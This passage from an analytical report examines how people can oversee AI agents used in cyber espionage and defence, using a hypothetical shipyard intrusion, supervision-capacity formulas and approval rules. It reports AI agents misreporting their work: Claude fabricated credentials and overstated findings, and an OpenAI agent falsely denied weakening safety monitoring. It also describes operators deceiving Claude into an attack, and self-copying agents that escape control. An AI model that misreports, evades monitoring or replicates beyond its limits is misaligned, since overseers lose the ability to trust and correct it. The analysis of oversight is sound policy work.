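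Wood also argues that approvals can be misleading, because people who defer to a machine's recommendations hand over their judgment even if they formally make every choice. A commander who plans carefully and then lets the system act on its own may have more control than one who accepts whatever it proposes.

### Two approvals at the shipyard

The officer in the shipyard case gave an order but reserved the right to approve two steps, the break-in and the removal of the drawings, before each took place. One way to check for tracking is to change one fact at a time and ask whether the agents would act as the officer would want.

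| Suppose that | The officer would want the agents to | Would they? |
|---|---|---|
| A stolen password also opens the engine supplier's systems | Stop and ask | Yes, if separate software blocks the supplier's addresses. Otherwise it depends on how they read the order |
| A machine inside the network turns out to run the dockside crane | Leave it alone | Only if they recognise what it does |
| An ally hands over the same drawings at noon | Withdraw | Only if someone tells them and they obey |
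| The folder of drawings also contains payroll records | Leave the payroll behind | Yes, if the officer notices at the second approval and the data has not already left |

The number of approvals is a poor measure of control, because an approval solves the problem only in the last row. In the first two rows, the solution depends on what the officer wrote down and blocked beforehand, and on what the agents can recognise. In the third, it depends on whether anyone can reach the agents. A third approval would help with the supplier's password if the agents had to stop at every new organisation, but it would not help with the crane if they failed to recognise it.

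The second half of the tracing condition is easy to satisfy here, because the officer knows who will have to explain the operation if it goes wrong. The first half is harder, because the officer approves the break-in based on a report the agents wrote, and so must know that agents sometimes report success falsely. The officer must also know what the agents have already done by the time the request arrives. GTG-1002's agents, for example, ran their attack code against a target before asking permission to exploit it. If only the colleague who built the system understands these things, and that colleague regards the consequences as the officer's problem, the operation fails the tracing condition despite both approvals. Training the officer or making the builder share responsibility for how the service uses the system would fix this.

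Outsiders can rarely check this condition in real operations. Anthropic could see that GTG-1002's operators approved certain steps, but not how well they understood what they were approving.

### Control over an unlawful attack

A spy or a criminal can meet both conditions and so have meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. Both conditions hold because the weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander understands both the weapon and the blame that may follow, but the attack is still deliberately unlawful. They conclude that meaningful control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

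The lone operator in the Acronis case may be a real example of meaningful human control. This person built the system, so presumably understood it, and almost certainly knew that victims would object. When the agents skipped the Honduran base, they appeared to be following the operator's reasons even though the operator was not choosing the targets. A few skipped targets are weak evidence of how the agents would behave in general, but the operator's criminal purpose does not count against control.

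Baum and colleagues cite Herman Veluwenkamp's argument that a system must track the reasons people really have, not just whatever motivates its user. An extortionist has a real reason to leave victims alone, so agents that rob them efficiently would fail this test. But this reading makes good conduct part of the definition of control. It implies that the extortionist lacked meaningful control over an attack that went exactly as planned, which is strange to say about someone most people would want to hold fully responsible. It seems clearer to ask separately whether a person controlled the attack and whether the attack was justified.

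Wood avoids the issue by assuming that users act in good faith and try to obey the law. That assumption is reasonable for deciding what a law-abiding army should do, but it would hold for few of the people whose accounts Anthropic banned for hacking.

Happe and colleagues argue that human approval prevents accidents by well-meaning users but not deliberate harm. They add that it protects even well-meaning users less than it appears to. Someone who hands a task to an interactive tool like OpenClaw may see the request and the result but not the steps between them.

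Meaningful control does have some benefits for the victim. A service that controls its agents can keep them away from the crane, so the shipyard may lose its drawings without anyone being hurt. There is also a person who can explain why the operation happened and what limits it had, and who, in Baum and colleagues' terms, owes an answer to those it harmed. But a secret service will not normally volunteer that answer, and the shipyard may never find out whom to ask.

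## How much one supervisor can check

The officer in the shipyard case has one target and two approvals to give, which leaves plenty of time to read what the agents send. But a service that owns such agents will want to run them against many targets at once, since that is much of the reason for having them. The officer's reading time then becomes scarce. Engineers have worked on a similar problem with robots and drones for decades, and their methods give a rough idea of how much one officer can check.

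### Supervisory control and fan-out

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the idea of supervisory control, in which a person gives a machine a goal, the machine does the work with its own sensors and controls, and the person checks on it periodically and intervenes when something goes wrong. A pilot who sets an autopilot and watches the instruments works this way. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan noted in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (2005) that people increasingly had to manage several such processes at once.

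Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, offered a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can run, a number they called fan-out. It depends on two times. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while nobody pays attention to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to set it right. Suppose a robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. It uses a tenth of the person's time, so one person can run ten of them. In general:

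fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The extra one is the robot that the person is helping at that moment.

Anthropic's two worked examples from the 2025 espionage campaign include run and review times that can be used in this formula. For the break-in, a run took 60 to 240 minutes and a review took 2 to 10, so one supervisor could check between 7 agents (60 ÷ 10 + 1) and 121 (240 ÷ 2 + 1). For the database extraction, the range is 7 to 73. Anthropic timed the work on one target, and several instances of Claude may have shared it, so these figures are better read as numbers of attacks than of agents.

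An operator with 121 attacks running would have to approve a break-in every two minutes for four hours, without a pause. Nobody could do that job well, but the formula doesn't account for that. It counts a review as finished when the person moves on, so careless two-minute reviews produce a much higher fan-out than careful ten-minute ones.

### Why the real number is lower

The formula also overstates how many agents one officer can supervise, because it treats the time an agent can work alone as time when the officer can safely ignore it. The simplest robot that Olsen and Goodrich describe drives in a straight line until it hits a tree, then stops and waits. An agent that strays into the engine supplier's network in its tenth minute keeps going and may appear to be making excellent progress. Olsen and Goodrich described a similar problem, in which a robot approaches its target quickly while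 heading into a dead end. If the officer wants to know about the supplier within 15 minutes, the neglect time is 15 minutes, however many hours the agent can run. If each review takes ten minutes, the fan-out is 2.5.

Anthropic's review times also exclude the time spent writing instructions. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot may run alone for a long time only because someone spent even longer telling it what to do. On this view, interaction time would include writing the long order for the fuel depot and some of the work of building the 2025 attack framework. A unit that reuses its instructions can spread that time over many operations.

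Then there is waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so machines that need help together have to queue. A machine also waits when its supervisor has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both delays to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

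In one simulation, each operator supervised four drones on a mission against air defences. Including the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67 percent. Most of that loss came from operators not noticing that a drone needed attention. Even in a highly automated version, where operators handled only the exceptions, the number fell by 36 percent.

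Those percentages are specific to that simulation and are weak evidence about hacking. The last column shows how Anthropic's figures would change if each attack waited 20 minutes for the operator's attention. The 20-minute wait is a guess.

| Case | Agents work for | Review takes | Ceiling | Ceiling with a 20-minute wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in, short run and slow review | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 | 3 |
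| Break-in, long run and quick review | 240 minutes | 2 minutes | 121 | 12 |
| Data extraction, short run and slow review | 120 minutes | 20 minutes | 7 | 4 |
| Data extraction, long run and quick review | 360 minutes | 5 minutes | 73 | 15 |

The 20-minute wait is the biggest problem where reviews are shortest, because it lengthens a quick review by a much larger proportion than a slow one. The very high numbers therefore hold only if the supervisor is always free when a review is needed.

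Switching between attacks also takes time. An operator who turns from a bank to a chemical company has to recall which network this is, what the agents have already tried there and what the limits are. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort per robot to rise with the number of robots, because short-term memory holds only a few such details. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. The formula assumes they are busy all the time. Keeping to 70 percent would lower the 121 to about 85 and the 7 to about 5, before accounting for any waiting.

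In experiments, people have controlled modest numbers of robots at once. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, which used simulated robots, the benefit of adding more levelled off at about eight. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on military robot swarms, cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve. The limit depends heavily on the task and on how the person gives orders. Giving one command to a whole group takes little more effort than commanding a single robot. Orchestrators work in a similar way, with the operator instructing one program that directs the agents. This makes commanding easier but doesn't reduce how much the operator has to check.

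### What one approval covers

Anthropic reported that the 2025 campaign peaked at several requests a second. At two requests a second, the agents would make 14,400 requests in two hours, and the person who has to approve the next stage would receive a single summary of them. Reading every request for five seconds would take 20 hours.

The assumption may well be too high, since it applies a peak rate to the whole two hours and the traffic may have covered several targets. Even at a tenth of that rate, the agents would take 1,440 actions, and reading them would take two hours. In Anthropic's example, at most ten minutes are available for that review.

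Spot checks do not help much with this many actions. Suppose that 10 of the 14,400 actions were attempts to log in at the engine supplier. If the officer picks 100 actions at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the ten is about 7 percent. For an even chance, the officer would have to read around 960. Searching the log for the supplier's addresses would find all ten, but someone has to think of the supplier first. The officer can check a log this large only by searching it, and usually relies on the summary for ideas about what to search for.

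The approval also covers whatever the agents do next. In Anthropic's example, after the operator approved, the agents broke in, established a foothold, listed the internal services and looked for administrators' pages, all without stopping again. The operator had therefore authorised an unknown number of further actions when accepting a summary of several thousand earlier ones.

### What people catch when they check an agent's work

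The closest experimental evidence on this kind of review comes from programmers and web users, not people running intrusions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small Python tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, had an error that the automatic checks caught on two, and had an error that the checks missed on the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could test the code themselves.

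The reviewers failed to fix the hidden error in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed the error as when they had found it, so asking them whether they felt sure would have done little to identify the missed errors.

Programming skill seemed to help. The advanced programmers caught 57 percent of the hidden errors and the beginners caught 17 percent, although the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents did not help. A cyber unit may therefore be choosing the wrong supervisors if it selects them for their experience with agents rather than their own ability to break into a network.

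A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task just before had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. An officer who has just caught an agent inventing a password will probably read the next report closely, but may pay less attention to the fifth report after that.

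Participants who dealt with the hidden error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8 minutes. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the code. Even so, 10.8 minutes on a single function is longer than the GTG-1002 operators spent, in Anthropic's example, on a report covering hours of work.

The 61 percent failure rate is not a reliable estimate for cyber operators. The researchers planted errors that were meant to be hard to see, and participants caught between 8 and 75 percent of them, depending on the task. Professional operators have far more to lose and know more than most of these participants, who mainly rated themselves as intermediate programmers. But each participant could see all the code, while an operator who sees only a summary can't find an error that the summary leaves out.

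Programmers at work show some of the same habits. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers put much of their effort into oversight before the agent started, setting limits, agreeing on a plan and dividing the job into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent run. Most checked the result afterwards, and they saved time by, for example, reading the agent's plan instead of its code or trusting code that passed its tests.

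This was an interview study, so it describes what people say they do and cannot show how many errors got through. Two of the shortcuts would be worse in an intrusion. An agent's test of its own attack code shows that the code works, but the officer also needs to know whether it worked on the right machine and whether anyone there will be hurt. A break-in at the engine supplier would pass such a test. The developers also tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar, and someone else's network is always unfamiliar at first. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

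The developers' habit of not watching their agents may carry over less well. The researchers think they could do without watching because they gave the agents small, quick tasks. Someone supervising a four-hour run would have more reason to look in. But one developer found that giving a straying agent the right context did not correct it, and had to stop it and start again. Starting again does not undo what agents have already done inside a network.

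Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent that operates a computer as a person would, using 48 participants and live websites. The strategies differed in how people divided the work with the agent and how closely they stayed involved. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to more reliably than it affected whether they could correct one they could see. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but did much less to help people stop the ones that still occurred. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that their judgment was needed.

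That last finding probably applies more strongly to hacking. Most people can recognize a wrong purchase on a website, but a login attempt at the engine supplier looks like the one before it, and the officer has to know whose address it is to notice that anything has changed.

Supervision can also work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites earlier systems that performed better with a person in the loop than without one. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on web pages built to trick users. This made them less likely to fall for the tricks on 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight of them said they switched between reading the agent's written plan and watching its actions, and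 often missed actions as a result.

An agent working on a web page can stop at the first surprise with little loss. Agents in a cyber operation will meet surprises throughout the day, and an intelligence service that has spent months on an operation against a shipyard will be reluctant to have them stop at the first one.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. The best evidence on soldiers comes from a test of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets'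 results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had taken the same test three years earlier.

In trials where the AI's recommendation contradicted their first answer and they could see the truth for themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. Those figures understate the problem because they include many trials in which the recommendation was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, the researchers estimated, after adjustment, that the cadets switched 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent.

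The cadets did clearly better, and training is a reasonable explanation, but not the only one. They were also better at recognising the aircraft before anyone advised them, although the adjusted estimates account for that, and three more years of AI in the news may have made them warier. They did consider how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers nearly twice as often for one described as extensively tested as for one still in testing.

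Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. A supervisor who dismisses an agent's correct warning that a server belongs to a hospital would make the same kind of mistake, and adding more approval gates would not prevent it.

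The experiment probably makes approval look safer than it is. The cadets committed to an answer before hearing the machine's, but at an approval gate the agent's recommendation comes first. People agree with a machine more readily in that order, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). The cadets could also see the aircraft, whereas the officer sees only what the agents wrote about the shipyard. Finally, the test could not measure what happens when the machine fails to raise an alarm.

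Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that overseeing AI agents gradually makes people worse at it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and becomes less able to take over in an emergency. People who approve one request after another also stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this fatigue and concludes that sending people too many requests can make a system less safe.

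*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment. Some of its evidence on experienced developers comes from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the position paper, so the two works are not independent. Much of the evidence on lost skills comes from other fields, but the same loss is plausible among cyber operators. Today's supervisors learned to break into networks by hand and often notice when a report seems wrong. Their successors may have spent their whole careers reading reports. A service could slow the loss of skills by rotating people between supervising agents and doing the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotation, though mainly to protect attention.

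### What the supervisor is told

Even a rested, skilled reviewer depends on what the agent reports. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results during the 2025 campaign and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to validate every claim.

A false password is the easiest of these to catch, because the next login fails. The public information is harder to catch, because someone has to know the subject well enough to recognise it. Both mistakes hinder the attacker, who therefore has a reason to find them. But a false statement about limits does not hinder the operation. If the agents falsely report that they stayed inside the shipyard's network, the service may not learn the truth until the engine supplier's government complains.

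Omissions are worse, because they leave the reader nothing to check. OpenAI reported in autumn 2026 that some of its agents had failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, and that one had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring.

A report can mislead even if no agent writes anything false. In a system with an orchestrator, one agent tries the passwords, another sorts the results, and the orchestrator condenses both for the officer. Mitchell and colleagues note that such systems fail when one agent does not pass on something that another needs. The agent that tried the supplier's password may have recorded it properly as attempt 212 of 600, but the summary the officer reads, "600 credentials tested, 14 valid", does not mention the supplier.

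The remedy is a source of information that the agents do not write. If all their traffic passes through a separate program that records every address, the officer can compare that record with the summary. The record can show that the agents contacted the supplier, but not why they did so or what kind of machine answered.

Asking a second agent to check the first takes less effort. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did something similar, trusting a result more when two agents agreed. This works best when the agents are really different, because two copies of one model reading the same incomplete log may well agree because they miss the same things.

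Some operators react by trusting the agents too little. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, identifies this as one obstacle to responsible use and attributes it to the opacity of agents' decisions. Given what Claude told its operators in 2025, some distrust is sensible. But an operator who validates every claim spends much longer than ten minutes on a review, which lowers the fan-out.

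### Stealth against records

A software company loses little by asking its agents to report more often, but in an intrusion each report is a risk. The defender may notice a message leaving the victim's network, and can learn what the intruder did from a log on the victim's machine. Attackers therefore want their tools to send little and clean up afterwards, while a supervisor wants messages that arrive in time to act on and a full record to read later.

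The severity of this conflict depends on where the agent runs. In the 2025 campaign, Claude ran on Anthropic's servers, so its findings had to leave the victim's network anyway, and the files it kept may not have added any traffic there. But this arrangement also let Anthropic see what the attackers were doing.

By contrast, an agent that works alone inside the victim's network can choose its next step without contacting anyone, so every report is an additional message that might give it away. The Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents are meant to work this way, reporting as little as possible and erasing themselves. Their supervisor could not stop a mistake in progress and might never learn of it. Because such an agent takes up none of its supervisor's time, the fan-out formula gives the strange result that one person could run any number of them.

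Attackers' records are not safe either. The public knows what the agents in the Taiwan and DeepSeek cases decided only because somebody kept records and failed to protect them. A careful service might decide to keep fewer records, but its security staff would then be deleting the files the officer needs to find out whether the agents ever tried the supplier's password. Criminals have even more reason to keep fewer records, because prosecutors can use a complete log as evidence.

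To reduce the conflict, an agent could store an encrypted log and send it in one piece as it leaves. This would allow a proper review afterwards but no intervention during the operation, and the log would be lost if the defenders cut the agent off first. Alternatively, the agent could report only in a few defined situations, such as when it reaches a new organisation's network. The officer could still intervene if the agent recognised the situation and reported it truthfully.

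Fixed limits avoid the problem because a program can block the supplier's addresses without reporting to anyone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, found that they wanted an agent to be reliable, bounded, observable and reversible before giving it more freedom. A silent agent in a foreign network is barely observable, and nobody can reverse a theft once the drawings have left the network. The service therefore has to depend on the agent being reliable and bounded, and must ensure both before deploying it.

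## Which decisions should wait for a person

An intelligence service can settle many questions before an operation starts, such as which networks its AI agents must never enter. Other questions depend on what the agents find. When one comes up, the agents can act on their own judgment or stop until a person answers. Stopping takes time, and the usual objection is that the enemy will keep operating during the delay.

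### The argument from speed

The opinion article in The Cipher Brief makes this argument using the OODA loop, a military model in which a fighter repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. AI can reduce the time for the first two steps to almost zero, but the whole loop still runs at human speed if a person makes the decision. An enemy who lets a machine take all four steps completes the loop orders of magnitude faster and defeats the side that waits for approval.

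A British official has made the same argument about weapons. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes the official as saying, "Our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." The Greek newspaper To Vima identifies the official as Al Carns, the armed forces minister, who wanted the option of removing the human from the loop in exceptional cases.

The argument works only if the two sides are racing each other. A defender who needs ten minutes to approve a response may lose the network if the intruder can spread in five, but a spy who needs ten minutes to approve a break-in usually loses only that time. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises AI agents for "network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. That phrase groups the two cases together, although delay does much more harm in the first.

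### Defence, where minutes can matter

Defenders are often in a race with attackers. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack that uses it. According to The Cipher Brief, that average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. It was projected to fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028. Most organisations have longer than this because the first attack doesn't hit everyone, but none of them knows beforehand whether it will be the first victim.

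Intruders also move quickly once they are inside. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get beyond the first machine, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. These are the company's own figures, and it sells protection against such attacks. If the figures are roughly right, the fastest case leaves no time for human review. In the average case, a ten-minute review would finish in time if it started at once, but a minute too late if a busy supervisor took 20 minutes to get to it.

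Air Force officials have drawn different conclusions. Lt. Gen. Thomas Hensley, who commands Air Forces Cyber, said in August 2026 that agents now do intelligence work and coding in minutes or seconds that used to take months or years. "We must field defenses that move just as fast," he said, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks*. Seven weeks later Wanda Jones-Heath, the department's principal cyber adviser, said that AI should present information and "the human must always make a decision". MeriTalk's *DAF Cyber Adviser* reports that she also worried about what happens to people's skills if AI does all the work.

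Both can be right if the person decides in advance. A security chief can authorize agents to disconnect any office laptop that seems compromised, and the agents can then do it within seconds of an alarm. If the alarm was false, an employee loses an hour's work and a technician reconnects the laptop. If Jones-Heath meant that a person must approve each disconnection, her rule would put the network at risk to avoid losing an hour's work.

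The case for speed is weaker when the response could do serious damage. Cutting a hospital off from its patient records might hurt more people than the intruder would have, and an intruder who expected that response could deliberately provoke it. The Cipher Brief's example, installing an AI-written patch, falls in between. A technician can usually remove a bad patch, but on some machines a crash has immediate consequences.

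### Planned offence, where waiting often costs little

Attackers usually choose when to start. *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Maschmeyer, 2024) compares how long Russia-sponsored hackers spent preparing their operations. Most of the data-wiping programs they released around the 2022 invasion took at most a few weeks to prepare. They spent a month preparing an attack that cut off over 80 percent of the customers of UKRTelecom, a large Ukrainian internet provider, and two months preparing sabotage of the power grid. AcidRain, which permanently disabled satellite modems as the invasion began, probably took more than a year to prepare.

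One extra day for approval would have lengthened the preparation for the UKRTelecom attack by about 3 percent and for AcidRain by less than 0.3 percent. A day's delay at the end would have ruined AcidRain, whose value depended on its timing. But the planners presumably knew the invasion date and could have asked for approval beforehand.

If Hensley is right about agents, these percentages are out of date, and a day's wait is 24 times as long as the hour spent preparing an attack. The service should then judge the wait by what it loses during that day. The shipyard's drawings will almost certainly still be there tomorrow. The defenders might fix the flaw overnight, and the agents would have to find another way in, but agents that can prepare an attack in an hour can also replace a lost one more easily.

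Speed can also make an attack worse. In an earlier article, Maschmeyer argued that cyber operations face a "subversive trilemma" in which they can maximise at most two of speed, intensity of effect and control. Hackers who hurry have less time to learn how the target works, so they make more mistakes, and defenders are more likely to catch them. A stronger effect requires wider access, which also raises the risk of discovery.

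Jason Healey replied in Lawfare that this account of the limits of cyber operations ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer accepts that practice makes hackers faster, since the 2022 power-grid attack built on years of earlier attacks on the same kind of equipment. Agents may well also ease the trade-off by studying a target more thoroughly in less time. But even a skilled attacker should still gain some control by spending an hour checking where an attack might spread.

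Some attacks are time-critical, such as blinding a radar as aircraft approach it or disabling a server that is directing an attack at that moment. These cases support approving certain actions beforehand, but they have little bearing on espionage, such as stealing drawings of a patrol boat.

### Escalation and loss of control

The main argument for waiting concerns relations between governments. Just Security discusses what the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), which would run whole operations that now need tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least a million dollars. The Taiwan intrusion was much smaller, with up to eight agents working over four days.

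Rival states have hacked each other for decades with very little serious escalation. Just Security attributes this partly to the people in charge, who calibrated the operations carefully and could pause, redirect or abort them. Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) would make attacks on military systems more frequent, though they would probably not make governments more willing to start a war. Nobody understands well how these agents fail. If one spread into the systems that control nuclear weapons, or seemed to be aimed at them, a crisis could begin before anyone could explain what the agent was doing.

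That history may also reflect how weak cyber operations have been. Maschmeyer finds that most cyber operations in Ukraine were too weak to affect the war, and states seldom go to war over minor harm. If this weakness prevented wars, human approval may have contributed less than Just Security suggests. But agents that made attacks stronger would remove the protection that weakness provided, too.

People in charge have also failed to keep attacks within bounds. Stuxnet spread far beyond the Iranian plant it was meant for, which led a Belarusian company to discover it. Maschmeyer also cites the Morris worm of 1988, which its author designed as a harmless tool for mapping networks but which disrupted much of the early internet. AcidRain hit thousands of satellite customers across Europe who had nothing to do with the war. A person presumably approved each launch, so approval at the start is not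 enough to contain an attack.

Some evidence suggests that deliberate care helps keep malware under control. Russia's NotPetya worm spread out of control around the world in 2017. None of the more than 20 wiping programs used against Ukraine since 2022 has done the same. Maschmeyer attributes this to a clear effort to keep control, even if that meant weaker effects. The decision that most needed a person was probably whether to let the program spread by itself.

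Self-copying is central to the darker scenario in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025). A MAICA is a fully autonomous military agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. Dubber and Lazar argue that states will aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those supplies gives a government leverage. Some governments may want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed the country's leaders or cut it off from the internet. Fear of falling behind would push states to field these agents before testing them properly.

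Unlike a malfunctioning drone, which eventually runs out of fuel, a military AI cyber agent (MAICA) that had copied itself across many networks would not stop on its own, and defenders could never be sure they had found every copy. A dead hand is designed to act when nobody can be reached, so no approval rule can govern it once it is armed. A person can decide only whether to build and arm it.

One of three objections that Dubber and Lazar answer is that autonomous agents are too fragile to work unsupervised. They reply that network traffic follows precise rules and is easier for software to read than a battlefield. But an agent cannot tell from the label on a piece of traffic whether a hospital depends on the machine that sent it. Dubber and Lazar also point out that WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple worms with no intelligence, did more than $14 billion of damage. The worms show that a crude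 program can do great harm, but not that a MAICA would make sound decisions, so an agent could be dangerous and still too fragile to trust.

The next objection is that such large models could not copy themselves unnoticed. Dubber and Lazar point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that went undetected for a long time, and to poor monitoring on many networks. They concede that running one model across scattered machines would be slow and difficult, and expect it to lag a few years behind current capability. This is the most speculative part of their case. Copying itself is less speculative, since slides for the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme show an agent making copies for other devices.

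Dubber and Lazar doubt that states could simply ban MAICAs, because cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, inspection would expose the secrets that make them work, and leaked code spreads more easily than uranium. A Just Security article also describes a complete ban as unlikely to succeed. It recommends that governments promise to keep HACCAs away from nuclear command systems, and that high-risk operations require executive-level approval and a written risk assessment.

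Advocates of speed also argue that the human reviewer may contribute nothing. An article in The Cipher Brief says that if reviewers redo the machine's work, they waste the time it saved, and if they don't, there is little point in having them. The article accepts that reviewers in some settings still catch mistakes that AI is bad at noticing. A reviewer can also make judgments that don't require redoing the work, such as whether a foreign government would treat the next step as an attack.

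### Deciding by stakes, and treating silence as refusal

The speed argument is strongest for quick, reversible actions in defence, while the escalation argument is strongest for rare, irreversible actions in offence. A rule based on stakes can therefore address much of both concerns. Oktenli proposes such a rule for military systems in a Modern War Institute article. He doesn't want to slow agents to human speed, but he names three problems with letting them run while a person watches.

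An agent can finish its task before anyone reviews what it is doing. Oktenli therefore wants agents to pause before any high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrives within a set time.

Steps that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. Suppose the agents at the shipyard try stolen passwords on hundreds of staff accounts. A single failed attempt does nothing, but many systems lock an account after a few failures, and by noon the people who run the yard's fire alarms can't log in. Oktenli would give agents less freedom around critical targets, but that helps only when a step visibly involves one, and these accounts all look ordinary. The service therefore also needs to make agents ask for approval again after a certain number of accounts or organisations.

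The third problem is that somebody can talk a model out of its restraint. GTG-1002's operators persuaded Claude that their attack was an authorised defensive exercise. A false claim in a file could also mislead an officer's agents, for instance one on the shipyard's network that the engine supplier has agreed to security tests. Oktenli would protect a commander from a deceived agent by keeping the decision on permission outside the model, where no argument addressed to the model can change it.

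When an agent asks for approval and nobody answers, taking whichever option is easiest to reverse is a better rule than treating silence as refusal. In an intrusion, the two rules nearly always lead to the same choice, which is to stop, and doing nothing rarely makes matters worse. In defence, the easiest option to reverse is often disconnecting the machine. Treating silence as refusal is a poor general rule there because, if ransomware is encrypting a company's files, the damage done while the agent waits can't be undone.

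Whether an action needs approval should depend on its stakes as well as its reversibility. Stealing information can't be undone, so a strict reversibility test would require an officer to approve the copying of even a trivial document. Such frequent requests will cause approval fatigue.

### Eight actions at the shipyard

Suppose the service sorts its agents' actions into three groups. The agents may take actions in the first group on their own. Before taking an action in the second group, they notify the officer and wait half an hour, then go ahead unless the officer objects. Actions in the third group need approval, and the agents drop any that aren't approved by the end of the day. The table doesn't include contact with the dockside crane because the officer has banned it entirely.

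| Action | What a mistake could cost | Can the service undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the shipyard's public servers | The defenders notice | Little to undo | Alone |
| Try a stolen password on another of the yard's office computers | The defenders notice, or an account locks | Mostly | Alone, up to a fixed total |
| Stop and disconnect when the defenders seem suspicious | Lost time | Yes, by starting again | Alone |
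| Take over an administrator's account | The agents can reach systems they do not understand | Partly | Notice |
| Create a hidden account for returning later | Another intruder finds and uses it | Only while the agents can get back in | Notice |
| Break into the login server | A dispute with a friendly government | No | Approval |
| Try a password at the engine supplier | A new victim and a third government | No | Approval |
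| Send the drawings out | The theft itself, perhaps with payroll records | No | Approval |

Three approvals of ten minutes each would take half an hour of the officer's time, which is manageable even with several targets. Notice is less dependable, because a notice sent at three in the morning, when nobody is on duty, in effect lets the agents act alone. The service might therefore require approval for those two actions during unstaffed hours.

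People would argue most about the hidden account. An operator would say that returning through it is safer than breaking in again, and that asking for approval each time is a nuisance. A lawyer or diplomat might answer that the account outlasts the operation and leaves the shipyard open to criminals, so it needs approval as much as the theft does. The second view seems better for peacetime operations against a friendly country, because the service may lose access before it can remove the account.

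Some would drop the approval for the break-in because whoever ordered the operation has already agreed to it. That is reasonable if reconnaissance turns up nothing new. But if the agents learn that the login server also handles the yard's emergency calls, the person who gave the order did so without knowing this. One compromise is to require a second approval only when the findings differ from what the order assumed, though the agents would then decide whether the findings differ.

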